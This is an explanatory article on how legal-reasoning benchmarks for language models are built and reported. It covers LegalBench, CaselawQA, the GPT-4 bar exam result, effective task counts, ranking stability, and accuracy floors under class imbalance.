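# Benchmarking language models on legal reasoning: large task suites and per-task reporting

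## What legal benchmarks test and what they are used to decide

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal questions with answers or marking criteria agreed in advance. Researchers put the questions to a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to measure how well it does some part of legal work. Most people encounter benchmarks when a company or university group claims that its model beats a frontier model (one of the strongest general-purpose models of the day) "on law". They then have to decide whether to believe the claim and whether it matters for their own work.

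What legal benchmarks test and what they are used to decide depend a good deal on the user. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, sort the users of legal AI into judges, lawyers and the general public. A court sorting new filings by complexity needs something different from a firm reviewing contracts. Both have staff who can catch a mistake, but a member of the public who asks what a statute means usually can't tell if the answer is wrong.

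Legal benchmarks can inform very different decisions, and a model could be very good for one use and useless for another. In *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, the political scientists Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026) used a language model to collect basic facts, such as the type of litigant and the issue at stake, from all of the roughly 440,000 opinions that the US Courts of Appeals have published since 1892. This took about a week and $3,000, and they estimate that paying people the minimum wage to do it would have cost $1.5 million. The value of these savings depends on how often the model reads an opinion as a trained person would, which a benchmark made of court opinions can measure. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test from Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for legal work (models that carry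 out many steps on their own, with tools such as search). The company presents the test as a way for law firms to see which work they can hand to an agent and where lawyers must stay closely involved.

### The parts of a test

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. In one task, the model decides whether a contract clause gives one party the right to audit the other's books, records or premises. The task consists of that question, its instructions, the permitted answers (yes and no) and a set of clauses, each of which is a test item. The answer recorded as correct for an item is its label. For example, one clause grants a party access "at all times" to an information system and everything stored on it, and its label is yes. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the label, so 80 matches on 100 clauses make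 80%. A task suite is a set of tasks that researchers run together as one benchmark, and an aggregate score is a single number that sums up the whole suite. People who make claims about how well a model does at "law" usually quote the aggregate score.

Each item reaches the model in a prompt, the text that a user sends it, which here contains the question, then the clause, then a space for the answer. A zero-shot prompt gives instructions but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt includes a few labelled examples, such as the five that Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) set aside for most tasks in the prototype of LegalBench. Neither method changes the model itself. In fine-tuning, a developer changes an existing model by training it further on labelled examples, say a thousand clauses each marked yes or no, until its answers fit them better.

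A specialised model is one that has had further training for law, either on legal text in general or on specific legal tasks. SaulLM is an example of the first kind. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) describes models of the second kind, trained on labelled examples of the same 260 tasks used to test them, though with different court cases. The frontier baseline is the general-purpose model that a specialised model is compared with. The 2025 revision of the Lawma paper used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 as baselines, with zero-shot prompts.

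The paper's main claim is that small fine-tuned models beat large commercial ones, but the researchers warn that Lawma may not keep its lead on tasks from outside the two court databases behind their suite. The commercial models used as a baseline also become outdated quickly. The thirteen frontier models that Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared in *Legal Research Bench* all came out between February and June of that year.

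### Two databases of court decisions

CaselawQA takes its cases and labels from the U.S. federal courts. According to the U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure*, the 94 district courts are the trial courts, which settle the facts and apply the law to them. Above them are 13 courts of appeals, which check whether the trial court or a federal agency applied the law correctly, and then the Supreme Court. Most courts of appeals cover a region, called a circuit. They must take every case that a party properly appeals to them, and their decisions are effectively final for most litigants, as Hurwitz and Kuersten (2012) point out. The courts of appeals resolve tens of thousands of cases, while the Supreme Court hears fewer than 100. In both the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court, the judges in the majority explain the decision in a majority opinion, and a judge who disagrees may write a dissent.

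Harold Spaeth, a political scientist at Michigan State University, wanted every justice's vote in every argued Supreme Court case in a form that researchers could count. He released his database in the late 1980s with funding from the National Science Foundation. According to the Supreme Court Database's *The Collection*, it now goes back to 1791 and holds 247 pieces of information on each case, including docket numbers, dates, the legal issue, the winning party and each justice's vote. Social scientists rely on it for nearly all systematic work on the modern Court, and legal academics and journalists also use it.

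Donald Songer proposed a counterpart for the courts of appeals in 1986. There were far too many decisions to read them all, so Songer (1998), in *United States Courts of Appeals Database Phase 1, 1925-1988*, sampled 15 published decisions per circuit for each year up to 1960 and 30 per circuit for each year after that. Because each circuit contributes the same number of decisions in a given year regardless of its caseload, national figures have to be weighted. The first phase, which CaselawQA uses, has 15,325 cases, and later additions extend the series to 2002. George and Sheehan (2000), in *Deciphering Courts of Appeals Decisions*, list the kinds of questions researchers can answer with the database, such as whether one circuit is more liberal than the others or whether state governments do better than other parties when they appeal.

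Both databases depend on codebooks, the written rules by which annotators turn an opinion into entries in a table. Songer's runs to 269 pages for 221 variables. Some entries need little thought, such as where a case came from, which is coded from 1 to 16, with 1 for an ordinary federal district court and 3 for a state court. Others rest on a convention that a reader could dispute. In a criminal case, a decision for the defendant counts as "liberal" and one against as "conservative", whatever the judges intended. Spaeth writes in his *Online Codebook* that he followed convention where there was one, but that for many variables "none exists" and he set the rule himself. He also tells users they are free to redefine any variable in their own copy.

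Nobody designed either database to test machines. The CaselawQA task on "precedent alteration" is a clear example of how they were converted into tests. A precedent is an earlier decision that guides later ones. Under the Supreme Court Database's *Formal Alteration of Precedent* entry, annotators mark a case 1 if the majority opinion in effect declares that the decision overruled one of the Court's own precedents, and 0 otherwise. Phrases like "disapproved" or "no longer good law" are enough for a 1. The Court "distinguishes" a precedent when it finds the new case different enough that the old ruling does not govern it. This does not count as an alteration, because the old ruling keeps its full scope.

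Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this rule almost unchanged in their prompt. They told the model it would see a Supreme Court opinion, stated the rule with its exception for distinguishing, and gave the opinion. They then asked whether the decision overruled any of the Court's precedents, with A for yes and B for no. They asked the model to reason step by step and give its final letter in a fixed format so that a program could grade it.

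They did leave out two of the codebook's rarer rules. If the majority is silent, annotators may rely on a dissent that makes the change clear, as they did for *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Annotators also mark an older case 1 when a later majority says that it overruled something, even if the older opinion does not say so. *Braden* (1973) is marked 1 for this reason. The model is given only the majority opinion, so one that read *Braden* perfectly would answer no and be marked wrong. Such cases are few, but a label is a person's judgement under a particular set of rules, and it may depend on information that is not in the text given to the model.

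### From classifying text to producing legal work

Benchmarks used court labels before CaselawQA. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) combined seven existing English datasets on European human rights cases, EU legislation, contracts, online terms of service and American case law. It used Spaeth's database to sort the Supreme Court opinions in one dataset into 14 issue areas. In every dataset, the model either assigned categories to a text or picked one of several answers. Models at the time had to be fine-tuned on each dataset, with between 5,000 and 60,000 training examples. The benchmark was created partly because the legal technology industry put out many press releases about high-performing systems, and almost nobody was checking them independently.

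Newer models could follow instructions in plain English, so a benchmark task no longer needed thousands of training examples. In 2022, Guha and colleagues estimated that a legal professional could write a task with 50 to 100 labelled items in hours. They published 44 tasks and called for more. By August 2023 LegalBench had 162, many of them from practising lawyers and law professors. The texts were short because most models could then process only a few pages at a time.

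CaselawQA, which appeared in 2024 and was substantially revised in 2025, partly returned to the older design, with long texts, many labelled cases and a portion set aside for training. It is meant for legal scholars who must label thousands of opinions but can afford research assistants for only a few hundred. The paper calls this work "annotation" and makes no broader claim for it.

The benchmarks of 2026 have moved towards testing finished legal work. Drozdov and colleagues at the testing company Vals AI had practising attorneys write 413 research questions. To answer each one, an agent searches the web and a case-law database, then submits a written answer with its authorities. In Harvey's benchmark, by Grupen and colleagues, agents work from a closed file of documents. One task has the agent review the contracts of a fictional software company for sale at $458 million, find every clause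 that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

A memo can't be graded against a single correct label, so experts write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain, and another language model checks the answer against each one. The memo's rubric has 57 criteria. Both benchmarks use all-pass scoring, under which a task counts as done only if the answer meets every criterion, and Legal Research Bench also fails any answer with a citation that does not check out. Harvey argues that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because one of the two it misses could make the deal fail. That seems right for a memo to a board, but less obviously so for a first draft that a lawyer will review anyway.

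Rubric-based legal benchmarks have spread quickly. *PLawBench* (2026) applies rubrics to legal consultation, case analysis and document drafting, and *LexRubric* (2026) has 649 open-ended tasks in Chinese law with 12,337 criteria. Artificial Analysis reports in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) that it now runs its own version of Harvey's benchmark on 120 unpublished tasks, which Harvey also wrote. Developers of specialised models also use the new tests. *Thomson* (2026), the paper on Thomson Reuters' model of that name, includes Legal Research Bench among its evaluations.

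### What "legal reasoning" covers

American law schools teach legal reasoning as four steps: find the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. Suppose Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. The issue is which body of law governs the contract. The rule is that the Uniform Commercial Code covers sales of movable goods, while the common law covers services and real estate. A bike is a movable good, so the Code governs. LegalBench includes this example, but its prompt supplies the issue and the rule, so the model only has to choose between the two bodies of law. A model can choose correctly with bad reasoning or no reasoning. Guha and colleagues recognized this and also graded the model's written explanation for a small group of tasks.

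Most LegalBench tasks are further from the four steps than that. In 155 of the 162 tasks, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. The most common kind gives it a passage, often from a contract, and asks what the passage says or does. In the prototype, Guha and colleagues called the contract-clause tasks "classification" and distinguished them from legal reasoning in the classical sense. A year later, LegalBench put the same sort of task under "interpretation", one of its six types of legal reasoning. The wider usage is defensible, because lawyers spend much of their time working out what a clause does, and some classification is hard. To decide which standard of review an appeals court applied, for example, an annotator has to know the standards and follow the procedural history. But someone who hears that a model leads on "legal reasoning" will probably picture it building an argument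 from facts and authorities, when its score may come mostly from classifying clauses.

The agent benchmarks come closer to that picture, but they too use only questions on which experts can agree. Drozdov and colleagues included a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which rules out litigation strategy, client counselling, negotiation and any drafting choice with more than one good solution.

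## Choosing the tasks and deciding how many are enough

Legal benchmarks increasingly combine many tasks. Hu and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that a single task can't show how a model will do across real legal work. Legal work is varied, and a model's performance differs a good deal from one kind of work to another, so a model can do well on a small sample of tasks by luck. A larger suite gives a steadier average and lets a reader see the model's strengths and weaknesses. This argument is mostly right, but how much steadier the average gets depends on how different the added tasks are from the ones already there.

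Guha and colleagues wrote in their 2022 call for tasks that legal tasks differ in both the knowledge and the type of reasoning they require. This variety justifies using a large suite to compare two models only if the gap between them changes from task to task. If one model beat the other by the same margin on every task, a single task would be enough to tell which was better.

The gap between two models varies from task to task, sometimes by enough to reverse their order. In the 2022 prototype of LegalBench, J1-Jumbo beat Curie, a version of GPT-3, by 0.63 to 0.50 at recognising types of contract clause. These scores run from 0 to 1 and give each possible answer equal weight, however rare it is. On deciding whether a statute lets private individuals sue, Curie won by 0.55 to 0.35. Always giving the most common answer on that task scored 0.34, almost as high as J1-Jumbo.

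Current models are far stronger, but their ranking still changes from one benchmark to another. *Thomson* reports results for ten models on ten legal benchmarks, and six of the models came first or tied for first on at least one. Kimi K3 had the best score on understanding contracts, 77.2%, but the worst on questions from real users, 61.4%, while the other nine models scored between 84.3% and 89.2%.

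### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known claim about a model's legal ability came from a single exam. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Most US states require people to pass a bar exam to practise law.

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports the model's results on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two practical exercises, such as drafting a memo. GPT-4 scored about 297, and 270 is enough to pass in the vast majority of states that use the exam.

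Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10%". The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and the closest match was a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed the July exam. The median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. On the July chart, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

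Martínez also made two narrower comparisons, one with first-time candidates and one with people who had passed. No full set of scores for first-time candidates is public, so Martínez assumed a bell curve, took its mean from national figures and calculated its spread from New York's pass rate. For people who had passed, Martínez used the same curve but excluded scores below 270.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and exercises |
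|---|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45th-percentile figure (48th in the paper's abstract) is low partly because the comparison leaves out everyone who failed. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. But Martínez seems to have the stronger argument about the percentile, because a claim about test takers in general shouldn't rest on a group made up mostly of people who have already failed once.

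Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6%, close to the original 75.7%, so that score is reliable. The essay score is less so, because Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers by people who had passed the bar exam in Maryland, and it is unclear what marks those answers had received. The graders were lawyers, but they reported no training in marking bar exams and did not at first mark blind.

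The overall score also doesn't show how much GPT-4's accuracy varied by subject. Katz and colleagues found that it got 88.1% of the multiple-choice questions right in contracts but only 61.1% in civil procedure, and that it scored below the average student in torts and constitutional law. With about 28 questions per subject, the difference between contracts and civil procedure is probably real, but GPT-4's two-point lead over students in civil procedure could easily be due to chance.

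More tasks, with more questions in each, would have made these differences clearer, but they wouldn't have corrected the choice of comparison group. They also wouldn't have answered Martínez's other objections, that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state, and that practising lawyers' work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

### How LegalBench gathered its tasks

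Guha and colleagues wanted a benchmark that lawyers had helped to design. In August 2022 they used mailing lists and conferences on computational law to ask legal professionals for tasks that tested an interesting reasoning skill or would be useful in practice. They checked whether each submission was legally correct and made a valid test. They also used unreleased data that legal scholars had labelled by hand for their own research, and they converted public datasets into tasks. The 162 tasks came from 36 collections of text.

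This method brings in expertise that computer scientists lack, but it doesn't give a representative sample of legal work. The suite contains what contributors chose to offer and what somebody had already paid to label. Guha and colleagues acknowledge a skew towards American law and contracts, which they attribute to how common such documents are and the commercial interest in them. The suite has 118 interpretation tasks, 17 on issue-spotting, 12 that ask for a legal conclusion, 10 on the rhetoric of legal arguments and 5 that ask the model to recall a rule. Interpretation therefore makes up 73% of any plain average over tasks.

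The tasks also fall into families, meaning groups that researchers made from the same source in the same way. Seven families account for 127 of the 162 tasks.

| Family | Tasks | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| CUAD | 38 | Whether a contract clause is of a given type |
| MAUD | 34 | The answer to a multiple-choice question about a merger agreement |
| Learned Hands | 16 | Whether a post on a legal advice forum raises a given area of law |
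| ContractNLI | 14 | Whether a contract excerpt fits a given statement |
| Supply chain disclosures | 10 | Whether a company's disclosure covers a given kind of information |
| OPP-115 | 9 | Whether a privacy policy clause discusses a given issue |
| Diversity jurisdiction | 6 | Whether a federal court can hear a claim between citizens of different states |
| Everything else | 35 | Various |

CUAD shows how much the number of tasks depends on how researchers divide up their data. It is a single dataset of contracts in which annotators marked many types of clause. For LegalBench, Guha and colleagues turned each type into its own yes-or-no task, making 38 tasks. They could have used the same labels to make one task with 38 possible answers, and LegalBench would then have had 125 tasks in total.

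The families also limit what a breakdown can show. Sixteen of the 17 issue-spotting tasks use posts from the same Reddit forum, so a model's issue-spotting score mostly measures how well it reads posts by people with legal problems. Half of the conclusion tasks test only the rule on diversity jurisdiction.

### How many independent tasks LegalBench is worth

Suppose a researcher runs two models on all 162 tasks and records the gap between their scores on each. The gaps have variance σ² across tasks. If they were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/162. But tasks in a family share documents, annotators and wording, so a model with an unusually large lead on one CUAD task will probably have a large lead on the next.

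Let ρ be the correlation between the gaps on any two tasks in the same family, and assume that gaps in different families are unrelated. The variance of a sum has one term for each task and one for each ordered pair of tasks. Only pairs within a family contribute, so for n tasks:

variance of the average gap = σ² × (n + ρS) / n²

S is the number of ordered pairs within families. A family of m tasks has m × (m − 1) of them. The effective number of tasks is the number of independent tasks whose average would be equally precise:

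effective number = n² / (n + ρS)

For the seven LegalBench families, S = 38×37 + 34×33 + 16×15 + 14×13 + 10×9 + 9×8 + 6×5 = 3,142. The other 35 tasks add nothing to S if each counts as a separate family, though this overstates the effective number because a few of them also share a source. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 26,244 / (162 + 1,571), or about 15.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. At 0.2 the effective number of tasks would be 33, and at 0.8 it would be 10. Someone with per-task results for a good number of models could estimate the correlation. But even a modest correlation makes the effective number of tasks less than half the actual number, because so many tasks belong to two large families.

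This can change which model we judge better. Suppose the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. If all 162 tasks were independent, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about 1.5 points. With an effective number of 15, it is about 5 points. A three-point lead would look decisive if we ignored the families, but could well be due to chance when we account for them.

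The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many tasks are enough. With that standard deviation, establishing a five-point lead takes about 15 independent tasks, a three-point lead about 43, and a two-point lead about 96. Someone planning a suite should therefore first decide the smallest difference that matters.

Adding tasks to a large family can make the average less reliable. A hundred more CUAD tasks would lower LegalBench's effective number of tasks from 15 to between 6 and 7, because the average would depend even more on one set of contracts. Adding ten tasks unrelated to any in the suite would raise the effective number to 17. Giving every family equal weight would raise it to about 45 but would also change what the average measures.

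The effective number of tasks matters only for claims that go beyond the tasks in the suite. A legal scholar who wants exactly the variables in CaselawQA only needs to know how well a model labels them, so it doesn't matter that they come from just two databases. But for a claim about law in general, the 260 tasks would be equivalent to at most four independent ones if each database counted as one family with a correlation of 0.5. That estimate is probably too low, since a model's lead at identifying which court a case came from may not predict much about its lead at classifying decisions as liberal or conservative.

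The calculation also does not correct for a skewed choice of tasks. Fifty independent tasks in American contract law would give a precise estimate of a model's ability in that area, but not of its legal reasoning in general.

### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Choosing tasks that have little in common can raise the effective number of tasks. However, *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) found that more diverse benchmarks produce less stable rankings. The paper treats models as candidates in an election and tasks as voters that rank them. It measures diversity by how much the tasks' rankings differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they look random. It then measures how far the overall ranking can shift after changes that ought to be irrelevant.

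For seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's labels with random ones. This pushes the models' scores on the task closer together but should leave their order alone, so the task has less influence on the average. They then searched for the mixture of noise across tasks that changed the overall ranking most. The more diverse the benchmark, the more they could change its ranking, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two.

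GLUE, which has nine fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the noise reversed the order of 11% of model pairs. OpenLLM has only six tasks, but they range from common sense to mathematics. Its diversity was 0.82, and the noise reversed 54% of pairs. Zhang and Hardt also studied eleven other benchmarks, which rank models by how often they beat each other. For these, they added weaker models instead of noise and found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.61.

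These are worst cases, because the noise could replace up to 99% of a task's labels, which nearly removes the task. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half the labels intact, the share of reversed pairs for OpenLLM fell to 13%. All the benchmarks cover general language or images, so the effect could be larger or smaller for law.

Their comparison cases help in thinking about families of tasks. A benchmark made of one task copied a hundred times was perfectly stable but had no diversity. They also split ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, into 20 "tasks" of 50 categories each, and it still behaved almost like a single task. Dividing CUAD by clause type may have a similar effect, although some clauses are surely harder to recognise than others.

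If one model is better with contracts and another with court opinions, which is better at law overall depends on how much each kind of work counts. A diverse suite reveals this, while a suite of nearly identical tasks gives a stable ranking because it leaves out tasks that would change the order. Including unrelated tasks still makes the results depend less on which tasks the researchers happened to pick. But it doesn't determine how much contracts should count, which a user with a particular job in mind can decide better than the people who built the benchmark.

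Zhang and Hardt took their idea from Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting. It shows that with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. One condition is that adding a third candidate should not change the order of the other two.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that real benchmarks don't produce every possible set of votes. Stable rankings become possible if, for example, the models can be placed in an order where each voter has a favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The researchers looked for this pattern in MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. It held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures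 they tried. It is not known whether legal tasks have a similar structure, but the builders of a suite could run the same check on their own results.

A suite with many more tasks may be only slightly harder to game. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, and people also favour large suites because doing this for 162 tasks sounds like more work than doing it for five. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. When the leaderboard used a plain average, the median was 16 of the 57 subjects on MMLU and 13 of the 24 tasks on BIG-Bench Hard, which had a much longer list of competing models.

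Ranking models by how often each beats the others gave much better protection, with medians of 44.5 subjects and 22 tasks. These figures assume that training on one task does not affect performance on the others. That is doubtful in a suite with large families of tasks, because a model trained on the answers to ten CUAD tasks would probably improve on the other 28.

### The case for a few long tasks

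A large suite of small tasks can also give a precise measure of a skill that has little practical use. When a lawyer reviews a contract, much of the work is finding the important clauses in a long document. The original CUAD task required this search, but in the LegalBench version the model is given a clause and only has to decide whether it is of a certain type. A program generates the six diversity jurisdiction tasks by filling templates with names, states and sums of money. Guha and colleagues kept tasks quick to write so that lawyers would contribute, which also limits how deep a task can go.

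The tasks also vary in size, averaging 563 items but with as few as 50 in some. On a 50-item task, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out questions on which reasonable lawyers disagree, and that they test each step of legal reasoning separately, whereas a lawyer has to apply all the steps to the same facts.

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that legal evaluation should consist mainly of writing tasks, supplemented by multiple-choice and classification tasks, since lawyers mostly express their reasoning in prose. They want legal experts to write the rubrics, because automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer can miss a small change of wording that alters the legal meaning.

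Some evidence suggests that long tasks reveal differences between models that short ones miss. LegalBench scores for the ten models in *Thomson* ranged only from 76.8% to 84.3%, and the model with the highest score had the lowest of the ten, 55.5%, on Harvey's long agent tasks.

But a few long tasks are still a small sample, however detailed the marking. If a memo is marked on 57 criteria, a model that misreads the deal at the start may fail many of them at once. The criteria form a family, as the CUAD tasks do. Expert marking is also expensive and hard to do consistently. The eight written questions in the bar exam were the part closest to legal practice and the part where GPT-4 looked weakest, but their marks were also the least trustworthy.

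Which tasks to use, and how many, depends on what the buyer wants to know. A firm that needs help with merger reviews could reasonably ignore all 162 tasks in LegalBench and have its own lawyers grade a model's work on a dozen past deals. A dozen deals would be enough to rule out a model that regularly misses important clauses, but probably too few to choose between two good models.

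## Labelling the tasks and finding the floor and ceiling of each score

An accuracy of 78% means little unless we know the task's floor and ceiling. The floor is what someone could score without reading the cases. The ceiling is what a perfect reader would score, which is below 100% if some labels are wrong. Both depend on how the researchers made the test, and they published enough detail to work out both for several CaselawQA tasks.

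### From codebook to test questions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned the other variables in the two court databases into questions, as they did with precedent alteration. The answer options are the codes an annotator could have chosen. A few tasks, such as counting the appellants, require a number instead.

One variable can produce several tasks. Songer's codebook describes litigants in layers, for example private business, then agriculture, then single family farm. For each layer below the first, the researchers wrote a question and told the model the answers to the layers above. They asked 17 questions about each of the first and second appellants and the first and second respondents, which makes 68 tasks. They also split the Supreme Court's list of legal issues into 12 tasks, each offering only the issues from one area of law.

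The paper gives 38 Supreme Court tasks and 232 appeals tasks, which add up to 270 instead of 260. The full list in the paper's first version has 37 and 223, so "232" is probably 223 with two digits swapped. The published averages fit 38 and 222 slightly better. GPT-4 averaged 59.78% on the Supreme Court tasks, 63.42% on the appeals tasks and 62.89% overall. Task counts of 38 and 222 would give that overall average, while 37 and 223 would give 62.90%. The researchers may have counted one task under the other court, but the difference is too small to affect any result.

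They then searched the Caselaw Access Project, a digital collection of court decisions, for the majority opinion in each case and found 24,916. They put 70% of these cases in a training set, 10% in a validation set for monitoring the training, and 20% in a test set. Because they split the data by case and not by question, a model can't be trained on one question about a case and tested on another about the same case.

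Each case has labels for many variables, so the cases produced 718,971 items, 143,635 of them for testing. The tasks range from about two dozen items to 18,500, and the smallest probably have only about five test items each. A cheaper version of the test has 10,000 items, half from each database. It averages about 22 items per appeals task, which is too few to say much about any one task.

Ten of the appeals tasks are about citations in the headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that a publisher prints above an opinion. One is to identify the part of the Constitution that the headnotes cite most often. If the text given to the model doesn't include the headnotes, the model has to guess from the opinion, and a wrong answer is then little evidence of how well it reads.

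### The constant classifier

Many of the variables have one very common answer. COMMENT, for example, records whether a federal agency gave people a proper opportunity to comment. Most appeals don't involve this question, so nearly every case has the same label. A constant classifier, which always gives a task's most common answer, would be right on more than 99% of cases.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore randomly removed cases with the most common answer until they made up at most half of the cases in each task. After that, the constant classifier can't score above 50% on any task. It scores less on tasks where no answer is that common, and about 40% on the whole benchmark.

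Some models trained on legal text do worse than that. LegalBERT, a small model from 2020 that can read only about the first page of an opinion, scored 24%. SaulLM 54B, a much larger model, scored 47%. Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, averaged 71%, but it was not significantly better than the constant classifier on 88 of the 260 tasks. Some of those 88 tasks may have too few items to show a difference.

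When one answer is much more common than the other, researchers can also use a measure other than accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 cases are labelled "no" and 10 "yes". A model correctly labels 8 of the 10 "yes" cases and mislabels 9 of the 90 "no" cases. Its accuracy is 89%, one point lower than always answering "no", though the model is more useful.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each type of case, here 80% on the yes cases and 90% on the no cases. Macro-F1 also takes false alarms into account. For each possible answer, precision is how often the model is right when it gives that answer, and recall is how often it gives that answer when that answer is correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all possible answers.

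| Measure | Always "no" | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy after the cut | 50% | 85% |

When a task has two possible answers and test cases with the more common one are removed until both are equally frequent, accuracy on the remaining cases equals balanced accuracy, apart from random variation in which cases are kept. With more than two answers, the two scores differ. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 then give an answer with three test cases as much weight as one with three thousand, so a few rare cases can change the score a lot. Accuracy on the reduced set is more stable and easier to explain, but it is measured on an artificial mix of cases that doesn't match what courts produce.

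### Undoing the cut

GPT-4 averaged about 77% without the cut in common cases and 63% with it. The 77% seems to weight every item equally and the 63% every task equally, so the cut may not explain the whole difference. But LegalBERT rose from 25% to 54% when the researchers put the common cases back, and that gain surely doesn't reflect better reading.

The paper also reports that the constant classifier scores 41% without the cut. This is almost certainly its score on the cut data, because restoring the common cases raises the constant classifier's score more than any model's. The paper therefore gives no proper floor for GPT-4's 77%. For nine appeals tasks, however, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report what fraction of the common cases they kept, which is enough to calculate the floor.

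Call that fraction k. Let c be the model's accuracy on cases with the common answer and o its accuracy on all the others. The cut makes the two groups equal in size, so:

accuracy after the cut = (c + o) / 2

Before the cut there were 1/k common cases for every other case. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives:

accuracy before the cut = (c/k + o) / (1/k + 1) = (c + k × o) / (1 + k)

The constant classifier is right on all the common cases and none of the others, so its accuracy before the cut is 1 / (1 + k).

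TREAT records what the appeals court did with the decision it reviewed, such as affirming or reversing it. The researchers kept 71.26% of the common cases, and Lawma 8B, their fine-tuned model, scored 91.1% before the cut and 90.1% after it. These two scores imply an accuracy of about 96% on the common cases and 84% on the others. The score before the cut matches these estimates, since (96.1 + 0.7126 × 84.1) / 1.7126 is 91.1. It is far above the floor of 58%, which the constant classifier would score on the same cases.

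For COMMENT they kept only 0.13% of the common cases, and Lawma scored 91.7% after the cut. If it got every common case right, it got 83.4% of the rare ones right, and its accuracy before the cut was (100 + 0.0013 × 83.4) / 1.0013, which rounds to 100.0%. The constant classifier would score 99.9% on the same uncut data. Even with near-perfect accuracy, Lawma would have missed about one in six of the rare cases, the only ones a researcher would need a model to find.

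The "one in six" figure is itself based on very little data. Even 0.13% of all 24,916 cases would be only about 32, so the whole task has at most about 65 items for training and testing together. Getting 11 out of 12 answers right would give a score of 91.7%.

### A 94% score on an easy test

For an easy task, the constant classifier sets too low a floor. *The Overruling Dataset*, by Thayer, deLevie and colleagues, presents 2,400 single sentences from court opinions, and a model has to decide whether each one overrules an earlier decision. LegalBench includes the same sentences as one of its tasks. Among the samples on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, one positive example contains the words "we now explicitly overrule dupree", while a negative one is only a citation.

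In July 2024 the legal software company Paxton AI advertised 94% accuracy on this dataset for its citator, a tool that tells lawyers whether a case is still good law. Of the 2,400 sentences, 1,181 overrule something and 1,219 do not, so the constant classifier scores 51%, far below Paxton's result. But *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026), pointed out that even bag-of-words models, which count words and ignore their order, are almost perfect on it. Paxton's 94% is probably below the floor if the floor is set by the simplest method that works.

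They attached this criticism to the wrong headline, which was about a separate test of whether legal tools make things up. Paxton AI reported 93.82% on that test, but that figure excludes questions its tool declined to answer. The tool answered 83.3% of all the questions correctly.

The even split between the two kinds of sentence also makes a model's warnings look more reliable than they would be in real case law, where overrulings are rare. Paxton's citator found 99% of the overruling sentences and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. With equal numbers of each, about 90% of its warnings were correct, but at the same error rates only about 60% would be correct if there were 15 overruling sentences for every 100 others. CaselawQA's cut has the same effect. A scholar who runs a model on every Supreme Court opinion to find overruled precedents should expect a much larger share of false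 alarms than the benchmark suggests.

Gao (2025), in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, used a more realistic mix. The test set had about 1,000 Supreme Court decisions, of which 149 were overruled and the rest were chosen at random. The models were given the six sentences on either side of each citation. A model that never answered "overruled" would be right about 85% of the time, so Gao reported precision, recall and F1 instead of accuracy.

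Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that found more than 90% of the overruled decisions and had an F1 above 80%. Only Mistral Large had a precision above 80%, so at least a fifth of Claude's warnings were false. Current models would probably do much better, but the comparison with Paxton's test should still show that the same legal question is a good deal harder with realistic data.

### Is intercoder agreement a ceiling?

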